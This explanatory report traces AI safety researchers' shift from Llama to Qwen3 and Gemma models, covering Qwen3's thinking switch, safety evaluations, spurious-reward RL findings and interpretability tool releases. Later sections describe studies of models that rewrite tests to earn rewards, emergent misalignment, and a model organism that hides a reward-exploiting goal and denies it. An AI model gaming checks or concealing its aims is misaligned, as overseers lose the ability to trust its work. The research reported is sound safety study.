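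All six dense Qwen3 models fit on one 80 GB GPU, so a group could develop an experiment on the 0.6B model and repeat it on the five larger ones with the same hardware. The 14B and 32B models also filled the gap between Llama 3's 8B and 70B models.

### How one model learned two ways of answering

Qwen3 also let users turn thinking on or off, which controls whether the model writes a chain of thought before its answer. Until then Alibaba had offered separate models, such as Qwen2.5 for ordinary chat and QwQ-32B for reasoning.

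The Qwen team trained the 32B and 235B models in four stages after pre-training. The first stage was fine-tuning on written solutions to hard problems. The second was RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, which raised the 235B model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps.

The third stage added the switch by fine-tuning the models on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The examples with reasoning came from the models' own solutions to the earlier problems, and those without it covered tasks such as coding, translation and role-play. A flag in the user's message set which kind of reply the model should give. Replies without reasoning began with an empty reasoning block, so a researcher can turn reasoning off by putting an empty block at the start of the reply. The last stage was RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including obeying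 the flag.

Researchers can also cut the reasoning off at a chosen length and insert a sentence telling the model to answer now. The Qwen team didn't train this ability directly, but found that it came with training the model to answer both with and without reasoning. Researchers can use it to test how much reasoning a model needs, as well as whether it needs any.

The six smaller models learned the switch by distillation. They first trained on larger models' replies in both modes. They then generated their own replies, and training moved their next-token probabilities on those replies closer to a larger model's.

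The Qwen3 release left a gap for researchers studying what RL does to a model. Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025) noted in a correction that Alibaba did not release base versions of the 32B and the 235B. These were the only two Qwen3 models to go through the full RL pipeline. The smaller models had public base versions, but comparing them with their post-trained versions would mostly show the effects of distillation. Researchers who wanted both a base model and an RL-trained version of it had to do the RL themselves or use another model family.

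### The same weights with thinking on and off

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3's thinking switch to test whether reasoning makes small open models less safe. They gave harmful requests to four Qwen3 models, once with thinking off and once with it on, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the final answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
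|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Since both modes received the same requests, the researchers could compare the answers pair by pair. The change in the unsafe rate is:

$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

Here $b$ is the number of requests that got an unsafe answer only with thinking on, $c$ is the number that got one only with thinking off, and $n$ is the number answered in both modes. Requests with the same result in both modes cancel out, including those so blatant that the model always refuses. If thinking made no difference, $b$ and $c$ would differ only by chance, like the numbers of heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. The increase was statistically significant for the three smaller models. For the 8B model, a difference that large would arise by chance just over 5% of the time, narrowly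 missing the usual 5% threshold for significance.

Latif and colleagues also judged the reasoning. When they counted a response as unsafe if either its reasoning or its answer was unsafe, turning thinking on raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points. Some of that increase is automatic, because a model with thinking off writes no reasoning to judge.

The same study shows why two separately trained models are a poor substitute. OLMo 3, an open model family from the research institute Ai2, includes 7B Instruct and Think models trained from the same base. On one set of harmful requests, 9.8% of the Instruct model's answers were unsafe, compared with 15.3% of the Think model's. But Ai2 trained the two on different data and for different goals. The Instruct model's rate rose from 4.8% after the first stage of fine-tuning to 9.8% at the end, so training differences unrelated to long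 reasoning can evidently change the unsafe rate by about as much as the gap between the two models.

Researchers can use the switch to study what happens when a model writes out its reasoning. However, they can't use it to tell whether reasoning training made the model less safe, which was the question raised by DeepSeek's tests of R1, because both modes belong to a model that has already had that training. The Qwen team also trained the two modes on different examples, so the model may have learned to refuse differently in each.

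Turning off Qwen3's thinking mode does not stop all reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3 8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per AIME problem with thinking off and 11,394 with it on. Accuracy was 24% and 63% respectively. An AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits, so most of the tokens written with thinking off must have been reasoning. Researchers who compare the two modes are therefore comparing more reasoning with less, at least in mathematics.

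Results can differ between studies that use the same switch. *SafeRBench* (2025), like Latif and colleagues, found that thinking made the 0.6B model riskier, but it also found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and the 235B model riskier. The two studies measured harm differently, since *SafeRBench* also scored how easily someone could act on an answer. The switch avoids the need to compare different models, but the results still depend on the questions and the judge.

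### Neel Nanda's advice to newcomers

On 2 September 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, updated a guide for people who want to enter the field. The guide recommended Qwen3 as a good default family because each model had a reasoning and a non-reasoning mode, the models came in a good range of sizes, and most of them were dense.

Nanda rated Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3 as decent non-reasoning models, and reported hearing only bad things about Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The guide advised against MoE models in general because they are awkward for interpretability work and their size means renting or buying more GPUs.

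These reasons closely match two of the explanations for the move away from Llama. Llama 3.3 had no reasoning mode and came only as a 70B model, and Llama 4 was too large for most newcomers. Nanda didn't mention benchmark scores, licences or the value of matching earlier Llama results. Leaving out the last makes sense in advice to beginners, who have no earlier results of their own to match.

The guide put Qwen3 ahead of Gemma even though Nanda's own team had built Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope did not fit Gemma 3, so by September 2025 Gemma's advantage in tools applied only to older models. Nanda had also lost some enthusiasm for SAEs. The guide still told beginners to learn how to use them, but described the run of papers making small improvements to SAEs as a fad that was nearly over. It called interpretability of reasoning models a neglected area and predicted that the area would become important.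 Someone with those views would naturally favour a model family that can reason over one with better SAEs.

The guide is good evidence of what Nanda, an experienced mentor, thought mattered, and it probably influenced some newcomers. Nanda supervises junior researchers through MATS, a programme where newcomers to the field often write a paper within a few months. But the guide doesn't show how many readers followed the advice, or whether researchers outside Nanda's circle had the same reasons. It also came too late to have caused any of the moves in the spring and summer of 2025. A student who read it that September and started a project on Qwen3 would probably have published in 2026.

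By then Alibaba had dropped the switch from its new models. On 21 July it announced that, after talking to users, it would train reasoning and non-reasoning models separately to improve the quality of each, according to the AI news site ActuIA. On 30 July, Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, described this as a reversal of the April policy. The updated reasoning version of the small Qwen3 4B model also has no switch, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

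The April models remained available, and Latif and colleagues were still using them in work published in November 2026. For that kind of experiment, the newest release was less useful than the one before it, much as Llama 4 had been less useful than Llama 3.1 8B to researchers who stayed with the older model.

### Reasons given in papers

Some papers give Qwen3's switch between thinking and non-thinking modes as a reason for using it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou et al., 2025), which studies when a written chain of thought affects a model's decision, calls the 4B model "particularly suitable for mechanistic interpretability studies" because researchers can compare its internal activity in the two modes.

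Their test case was a music assistant that had to refuse requests for harmful or hateful playlists. With thinking off, they ran matched pairs of safe and unsafe requests through the model and subtracted the average activations to get a "safety direction", much as in the Llama 2 steering experiment. They then turned thinking on and measured how closely each step of the reasoning matched that direction:

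$$\alpha_s = \cos(h_s, v)$$

In this formula, $h_s$ is the average activation during step $s$ and $v$ is the safety direction. The researchers inserted a flawed step halfway through the reasoning. When the model's decision depended on its reasoning, the flawed step changed $\alpha_s$ for many steps afterwards. When the reasoning made little difference to the decision, the effect was small and soon faded.

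This experiment needed both modes because the direction came from one and the reasoning from the other. Both modes use the same weights, so a direction found in one at least refers to the same set of activations in the other. The researchers acknowledged that the model might still represent safety differently when it reasons. They chose Qwen3 partly to compare the two modes' safety directions, but left that comparison for later work.

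*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studied how models judge the reliability of sources, including what happens inside Qwen3 32B. It found that impossible statistics hardly lowered the models' trust in a source, and used the switch to check that this held with thinking on and off. Three Claude models in the study could also switch modes, but outsiders can't read their activations, so Qwen3 was the only one of the four that let researchers both switch thinking on or off and study activations.

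*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) justified its choice of Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1 on more general grounds, citing their range of sizes and visible reasoning. The distilled R1 models, including the Llama-based ones, could have met both needs.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave no reason for choosing Qwen3, stating only that they used the series to test their method. They had found that reasoning models often recognise a request as harmful but then reason their way to answering it, which accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed. To correct this, they fine-tuned the 8B, 14B and 32B models on reasoning with the faulty steps rewritten. In the 32B model, the average rate of unsafe answers across five tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while its average score on reasoning tests fell by less than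 one point. The team may have chosen Qwen3 because it offered the dense reasoning models of several sizes that this work needed, or they may simply have had it running already.

Of these four papers, one cited the switch as a reason for choosing Qwen3, one gave more general reasons, one used the switch but did not cite it as a reason, and one gave no reason. Papers that rely on the switch are especially likely to discuss it, so leaving the choice unexplained is probably more common in the literature as a whole. Most of the papers on distilled models from June and July 2025 also did not explain why they used Llama or Qwen.

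### Was Qwen3 simply the best open model?

A simpler explanation is that researchers took whichever open model was best at the time, and in 2025 that was often Qwen. When Qwen3 was released, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, wrote that Qwen had "dethroned Llama" as the default. Its reasons included the range of sizes, the switch for turning thinking mode on and off, and the licence, as well as the benchmark scores.

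In the Qwen team's own tests, the base version of Qwen3 32B scored 83.6% on MMLU, compared with 78.7% for Gemma 3 27B and 78.3% for Llama 4 Scout. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 61.6%, about ten points more than either of those models. But Alibaba never released this base model or one other, so researchers could download only the version of Qwen3 32B with further training.

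Much of Qwen3's lead over Llama 4 also came from reasoning. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 235B scored 62.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 69.8%. Maverick also did slightly better on a corrected version of MMLU, though Qwen3 was well ahead on a test that estimates how much people would like a model's answers. Interconnects wrote that the leading base models were close to one another and expected a reasoning version of Llama 4 to make Llama relevant again.

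The simplest explanation, that researchers moved to the best open model, fails because they didn't keep doing so. By November 2025, according to Understanding AI, the best open model was arguably Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its trillion parameters take up about 500 GB even at four bits each. In the autumn of 2026, safety and interpretability researchers were still publishing work on the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3.

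More plausibly, researchers chose the best model they could run. This is hard to separate from the explanations based on size and reasoning, since a group with one GPU would rule out Llama 4 before comparing scores. Researchers may well have then used scores to choose between Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Hardly anyone gives scores as a reason, but researchers have little need to explain why they chose the better model.

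Even so, benchmark scores can't account for the difference between countries, since researchers everywhere could see the same results. In Dunivin's count of single-family papers, those with a Chinese affiliation were about four times as likely to use a Chinese open-weight model as those with no visible link to China. Qwen's strength in Chinese may explain some of the gap, and familiarity with a domestic product may explain more.

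Researchers also had few alternatives because small dense models remained scarce. When Ai2 released OLMo 3 in dense 7B and 32B versions later in 2025, Interconnects called such models crucial for accessible fine-tuning. It said developers had underserved that need since Llama declined and Qwen decided to withhold some base models.

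## Mid-2025 to 2026: what a change of model family does to research results

A group that moved from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 8B got a newer model that ran on the same GPU, but it could no longer compare its results directly with earlier Llama results. How much this matters depends on whether research methods work the same way across model families. In a dispute about reinforcement learning (RL) that began in June 2025, researchers found that the same training could improve a Qwen model and make a Llama model worse.

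### The comparability cost

A measured result depends on the method, the model family and the interaction between them. Statisticians write this as:

$$Y_{mf} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_f + \gamma_{mf} + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y_{mf}$ is the score of method $m$ on family $f$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $\alpha_m$ is how far the method's average across families is above or below $\mu$, and $\beta_f$ is how far the family's average across methods is above or below $\mu$. The interaction, $\gamma_{mf}$, is how much better or worse the method does on that family than the first three terms predict. $\varepsilon$ is random variation between runs.

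Researchers who compare method A on Llama with method B on Qwen want to know the difference between the methods' effects ($\alpha$), but the scores also differ in the effect of the model ($\beta$) and the interaction between method and model ($\gamma$). Testing both methods on Llama removes the difference in $\beta$ but not in $\gamma$, so the resulting ranking may hold only for Llama.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose jailbreaks succeed 40% of the time against an undefended Llama model and 60% of the time against an undefended Qwen model. One team reports that defence A lowers the rate on Llama to 20%, and a year later another team reports that defence B lowers the rate on Qwen to 30%. Defence A leaves fewer successful attacks, defence B removes more percentage points, and both halve the rate. The two missing measurements could turn out in any of these ways:

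| Invented case | A on Llama | B on Llama | A on Qwen | B on Qwen | Better defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 45% | 30% | B on both |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 25% | 30% | A on both |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 45% | 30% | A on Llama, B on Qwen |

The published results fit all three cases. Testing A on Qwen would rank the defences on Qwen, but it couldn't distinguish case 1 from case 3.

The comparability cost is the extra work needed to repeat earlier results on the new family. For a complete comparison, the number of runs is:

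$$\text{runs} = M \times F \times R$$

where $M$ is the number of methods, $F$ the number of families and $R$ the number of repetitions. Take a team with a new defence that wants to compare it with four earlier ones, all tested on Llama, using three repetitions. If it stays on Llama and reuses the published scores, it needs three runs. If it moves to Qwen, it must run all five defences, which takes 15. The comparability cost is the 12 extra runs. A complete comparison on Llama, Qwen and Gemma would take 45.

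A team can reuse published scores only if it has the same test questions, prompts and way of judging answers. Otherwise it has to rerun the earlier defences even on Llama, so staying with Llama saves no work. Comparability is therefore the strongest reason to stay where earlier researchers published their full setup.

### What carries over to a new family

Datasets, prompts and most code carry over to a new model family because they don't depend on a particular model's weights. A team has to make new sparse autoencoders (SAEs), steering vectors and probes, and SAEs take by far the most compute to replace. Even for a steering vector or a probe, the team has to find the best layer again, since Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5 7B has 28.

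A team that changes model families also can't carry over its model organisms. It can fine-tune the new model on the same training data and then check whether the intended flaw has appeared, since it may not.

The same prompt format can affect models differently. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that base Qwen2.5 models did much worse at mathematics when given questions in Qwen's official chat format. If a team measures a model's starting score in a format that doesn't suit the model, later training can seem to teach mathematics when it mostly teaches the model to handle the format.

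### Random rewards that improved Qwen

The best-known evidence that a method's effect can depend on the model family comes from RL on mathematics. Normally a program rewards the model for correct answers, as in DeepSeek's training of R1. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random instead. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Spurious rewards like these often produced no gain for Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

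Random rewards should teach a model nothing about mathematics. A wrong answer is as likely to earn a reward as a correct one, so the training updates towards and away from each answer should cancel out on average.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested the two families side by side, with these results on MATH-500:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B (base) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
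| None | 40.8% | 32.5% |
| Correct rewards | 71.0% | 38.6% |
| Random rewards | 57.5% | 26.8% |

How much a change of model family matters depends on the research question as well as the method. Training with random rewards raised Qwen's score by 16.7 points and lowered Llama's by 5.7, so whether this training improves a model depends on the family. But correct rewards beat random ones by 13.5 points on Qwen and 11.8 on Llama, so a comparison of the two rewards gives nearly the same result on either family.

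The comparison is between a Qwen base model and an instruction-tuned Llama model, so the two differ in training as well as family. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained far less from RL than the base version did. Some of the apparent difference between Qwen and Llama may therefore come from instruction tuning.

### Why it happened

GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, limits how much one update can change a token's probability, often to an increase or decrease of 20% from its current value. A token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Shao and colleagues argued that this limit, called clipping, strengthens habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing program code without running it, and training with uninformative rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65%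 to over 90%.

In July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a simpler reason: Qwen's training data had included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Neither model exactly completed any of the LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which were published after Qwen2.5's release.

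The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The researchers concluded that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen recall answers.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results for the same models. They found discrepancies, which cast further doubt on the reported gains because a starting score that is too low inflates the gain.

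In August, Wu, Wang and colleagues disputed the memorisation account. They argued that random rewards work when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the test. In one of their tests, models had to apply newly defined mathematical operations. Neither family could complete the questions from partial text, which suggests they had not memorised them. Random rewards still raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. But on another unmemorised test where both models were strong, Llama gained less than one point.

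*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the clipping explanation by turning clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved, and often did better than with clipping. When clipping was on, it affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the paper calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. Clipping is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement.

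Chen and colleagues suggested that strong models benefit from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce. In support, they used random rewards without clipping to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek's reasoning model built on Llama. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, though training broke down about 50 steps later. This shows that Llama's architecture doesn't prevent such gains. The result is weaker evidence against memorisation, because they also describe the model's base and its teacher as contaminated with MATH-500 problems.

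### What the 2026 studies added

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They took problems that the model got wrong before training with uninformative rewards and right afterwards. They then copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, to see where this produced the correct answers. They traced answer retrieval to layers 18 to 20. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons there, they could raise or lower the model's score on memorised problems.

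The same procedure restored hardly any correct answers in Llama 3.1 8B, which is unsurprising because this kind of training had not improved Llama. A researcher who looked for the mechanism in Llama at the layers identified in the Qwen study would probably find nothing. Yan and colleagues also found signs of memorised test problems in Qwen3 8B, so researchers who had moved to the newer Qwen models still faced the problem.

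Memorisation can't explain everything, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main training and one trained on five billion more tokens, including selected, task-focused material. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, then tested them on made-up arithmetic problems. When the answers came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7.

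These gains varied widely. Each average covers 16 runs, and in one of them the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0%. A team that did a single run could have reported a very different result, so repeating runs matters as much as testing more model families.

The two versions have the same developer, architecture and size, but they responded differently to identical training. The effect of model family therefore depends partly on what a model learned before the experiment, which differs greatly between Qwen and Llama and can also differ between versions of one family.

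The training questions also matter. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3, reports that random rewards can help when the questions come from a narrow area the model is already good at, such as mathematics. With a broad mixture of questions, they made the models less capable.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause of the gains as an open question. Qwen could complete so many MATH-500 problems that memorisation probably accounts for much of its gain on that test, but the OLMo experiment shows that a model's earlier training can matter even without memorised answers. Whatever the cause, an RL method that improves Qwen on an old mathematics test may not improve Llama at all.

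The review also shows how much this area had come to rely on Qwen. Of the 46 studies it covers that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Some of these studies set out to investigate the Qwen result, so the figure may overstate Qwen's share of RL research as a whole. But a team that wanted to compare a new method with these studies now had a reason to use Qwen instead of Llama.

### Learning to game a reward

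Differences between model families also affect research on misbehaviour. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied when models learn to earn rewards by cheating. They gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two program files, one for the solution and one for the test that checked it. A model could edit both files and earned a reward if the test passed, so it could either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept any answer. The researchers separately checked whether the solution was correct and did not use the result in training.

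The researchers first trained eight models with RL alone, and only two, both from Qwen2.5, learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting RL. About 1.2% of those solutions involved cheating, which the researchers had not asked for.

After this, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B learned to cheat within 100 steps of RL and reached peak cheating rates of 80–90%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout. A team could therefore have concluded that a few bad examples were harmless or that they were a serious danger, depending on whether it had tested only Llama or only the two Qwen models.

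Llama 3.1 8B's resistance may not extend to the whole Llama family. The researchers also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% involved cheating. Llama 3.2 3B then cheated in about 80% of cases at all three levels, more than the two Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The researchers didn't repeat this on Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't clear whether that model would also cheat after seeing more bad examples. They suggest that differences in earlier training may explain its resistance, but didn't test this.

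A model that never cheats is of limited use to researchers who study cheating. Khalifa and colleagues tested their countermeasures on Qwen2.5 7B, which they describe as the most susceptible model in the study, and tried one of them on Qwen3 8B as well. On Qwen2.5 7B, removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. Susceptibility to cheating is a reason to choose Qwen that is unrelated to its size, licence or reasoning mode. The study therefore has no Llama results for the countermeasures.

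Accidental errors in the reward affect the families differently too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers reversed the rewards for a fixed share of the questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5 7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with no errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%. A standard formula for the useful signal left in the reward is:

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

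Here $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of correct answers that don't. $J$ is 0.4 when 30% of the rewards are reversed and 0.2 when 40% are. Llama therefore had twice as much useful signal as Qwen and still failed. The formula doesn't account for the choice of model, though that choice evidently matters a lot here. Qwen's memory of MATH-500 may have helped, so the result doesn't show that Qwen tolerates reward errors better on unfamiliar problems.

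### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful example makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) investigates why this happens, following work by Betley and colleagues in which the narrow examples were code with security holes. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and one trained on insecure code. The hypothesis is that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment training.

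If that is right, the effect should depend on how each developer did the earlier training, so it could well differ between Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Llama 3 has no 32B model, so repeating the experiment on it would also mean changing the model size. Any difference in the results could then come from either the size or the family.

The topic of the harmful training examples also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three model organisms, trained on medical, financial and sports examples respectively. Each gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its training topic. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. If one group trained Llama on the medical examples and another trained Qwen on the financial ones, a gap of nearly eight points between their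 results could come entirely from the topic.

The measure of misalignment can also hide differences between models. The same study scored how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of fixed misaligned answers relative to harmless ones. On ten held-out pairs of answers, the average shifts were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290, so the three models looked almost identical. A fair comparison between families therefore needs the same training examples, questions and measure. All of these are easy to reuse across families, which makes emergent misalignment easier to compare than results that depend on SAEs.

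### Using more than one family

One reason to keep using Llama is that researchers who leave it have to repeat old work to make their results comparable. But if methods work differently in different model families, the old results may describe only Llama, and adding more Llama results wouldn't make a general conclusion any safer. The same problem would arise if the field moved entirely to Qwen. Shao and colleagues, Wu, Zhang and colleagues, and Gupta and Joshi all recommend testing RL methods on several kinds of model.

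Researchers can do this without repeating everything. The team with five defences could run all of them on Qwen, which takes 15 runs, and then run only its new defence on Llama, which takes three more. It could use the Qwen results to rank the five defences under identical conditions, and the Llama results to compare the new defence with the published scores and check whether it works outside Qwen. Keeping Llama adds only a fifth to the work, which is one reason why it could remain in so many papers that use several families while fewer researchers made it their only model.

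The extra family should have a different training history. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both show signs of having memorised test problems, so finding a result in both is weak evidence that it is general. If results differ between Qwen and Llama, testing a third family such as Gemma or OLMo can help show which of them is unusual. OLMo's developers also publish versions from different stages of training, so researchers can look for when a difference appears.

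Testing several model families mostly takes a small lab more time, since models of 7 or 8 billion parameters can run one after another on the same hardware. Khalifa and colleagues used two A40 GPUs and needed at most 60 hours for any experiment. If every run took 60 hours, three repetitions would take seven and a half days on one family and just over three weeks on three. Comparing five methods in full on three families would take nearly four months, while the smaller design with 18 runs would take 45 days.

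Work that depends on SAEs takes more resources to repeat on a second model family, because each model needs its own set of SAEs. A lab without those resources could keep its SAE analysis on one family and use probes or steering vectors to check the main finding on another.

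## December 2025 to 2026: new tools for Gemma and Qwen, and projects that stayed on Llama 3

Researchers who moved their SAE work to Gemma 3 or Qwen3 in 2025 got newer models, but neither developer had yet released SAEs for them. Google released SAEs for Gemma 3 on 19 December 2025, and Alibaba released them for Qwen3 and its successor, Qwen3.5, at the end of April 2026. During the winter of 2025–26, a group of researchers connected with Anthropic was building new model organisms on Llama 3.3 70B.

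### Gemma Scope 2

Google's first collection covered every layer of the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models but only three layers of the 27B. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, from 270M to 27B, with a second set for the chat version of each. Building it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first collection, according to Google DeepMind's release announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

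The new collection also includes transcoders. An SAE shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. Much of that computation happens in the feed-forward network, or MLP, in each layer. A transcoder is a small network that imitates an MLP. It takes the same input, $x$, turns it into a long list of features of which only a few are active, and uses those to predict the MLP's output. Training reduces the error of that prediction:

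$$\lVert y_{\text{MLP}}(x) - \hat{y}(f(x)) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $y_{\text{MLP}}(x)$ is the MLP's actual output and $\hat{y}(f(x))$ is the transcoder's prediction of that output from the features $f(x)$. An SAE has the same parts, but its error is the difference between its reconstruction and the input $x$.

Transcoders make it easier to connect features in different layers. Inside a real MLP, the effect of one concept depends on whatever else is present. If a researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoders and holds the attention patterns fixed, an earlier feature $i$ contributes directly to a later feature $j$ by a simple product (leaving aside some rescaling between layers):

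$$f_i \left(w_j^{\text{enc}} \cdot w_i^{\text{dec}}\right)$$

In this formula, $f_i$ is the strength of the earlier feature, $w_i^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and $w_j^{\text{enc}}$ is the direction the later feature responds to. A researcher can find the features that contributed most, then the features that contributed to those, and so on back to the words of the prompt. This does not explain the attention patterns.

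Some features span several layers, so a tool trained on one layer captures only part of each. Cross-layer transcoders avoid this by modeling all the MLPs together, but their size grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the 270M and 1B models. For the larger models, the nearest equivalent is a crosscoder that covers four layers. So the most complete tools for following a computation exist only for models that are probably too weak for much safety research.

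Google DeepMind suggests using the tools for the chat versions to study jailbreaks, refusals and whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal state. Gemma 3 is an awkward choice for studying written reasoning, since Nanda's guide classed it as a non-reasoning model.

This large release came only nine months after Nanda's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. That decision concerned research on SAEs themselves, whereas the new paper, which Nanda co-wrote, justifies the collection by other researchers' growing use of SAEs to trace circuits.

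### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba announced its own collection of tools on 30 April 2026 (GMT8 Press, 2026), a year and a day after it launched Qwen3. The Qwen team published a paper on it the same month, *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The collection covers every layer of seven models but has fewer kinds of tool than Google's.

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B and 27B |
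| MoE models | none | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| SAE positions in each layer | attention output, MLP output, residual stream | residual stream |
| Chat versions | all five | Qwen3.5 27B only |
| Transcoders | every layer | none |

The team presents the SAEs mainly as tools for developers. In one example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the active features by strength, found one that responds to Chinese text and suppressed it. The model then answered in English.

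Many safety researchers chose Qwen3 because they could turn its reasoning on and off, but Alibaba trained the collection's Qwen3 SAEs on base models, which lack that switch. SAEs for the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked nearly as well on its chat version, so the Qwen3 SAEs may also work on Qwen3's chat models. But long reasoning training could change a model more than ordinary chat training does, so researchers would need to check. On Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* page, visitors can browse features from the one set trained on a chat model, but they can't run the model on their own text.

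Gemma Scope 2 came out twelve days before the end of 2025 and Qwen-Scope four months later, so neither can have caused anyone to leave Llama that year. Both may make people less likely to go back. Until April 2026, a group that moved from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 8B gave up Llama Scope and had to train its own SAEs. Since then it has been able to download a set covering all 36 layers. Alibaba's two sets for MoE models also make such models somewhat easier to study, although an SAE on the residual stream doesn't by itself show which expert produced a feature.

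### A hidden objective rebuilt on Llama 3.3 70B

Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had asked four teams to investigate a model with a secret goal. The model exploited flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and concealed this. In December, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that anyone could test auditing methods on it. Their model adds features to its answers that reward models supposedly score highly, such as film recommendations and needless decimal places, and denies having a hidden motive.

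The team gave no reason for choosing Llama, but its only white-box experiment depended on SAEs that Goodfire had already trained for Llama 3.3 70B. After two prompting tricks failed to expose the goal, the team summed each SAE feature's activations at the token that introduces the assistant's reply and examined the top 20 features. One was active wherever the model exploited a flaw, whether by recommending a film or quoting a country's population, and also on the documents that had taught the model about the flaws.

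In the original Llama, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, but also to text about machine learning. An auditor who saw only its usual meaning might have ignored it, and the team was unsure whether finding it would have helped. Still, the experiment shows that a ready-made SAE can be useful, because the team got a useful lead from one trained before its model organism existed. Anthropic's auditors had used an SAE trained partly on the hidden-objective documents.

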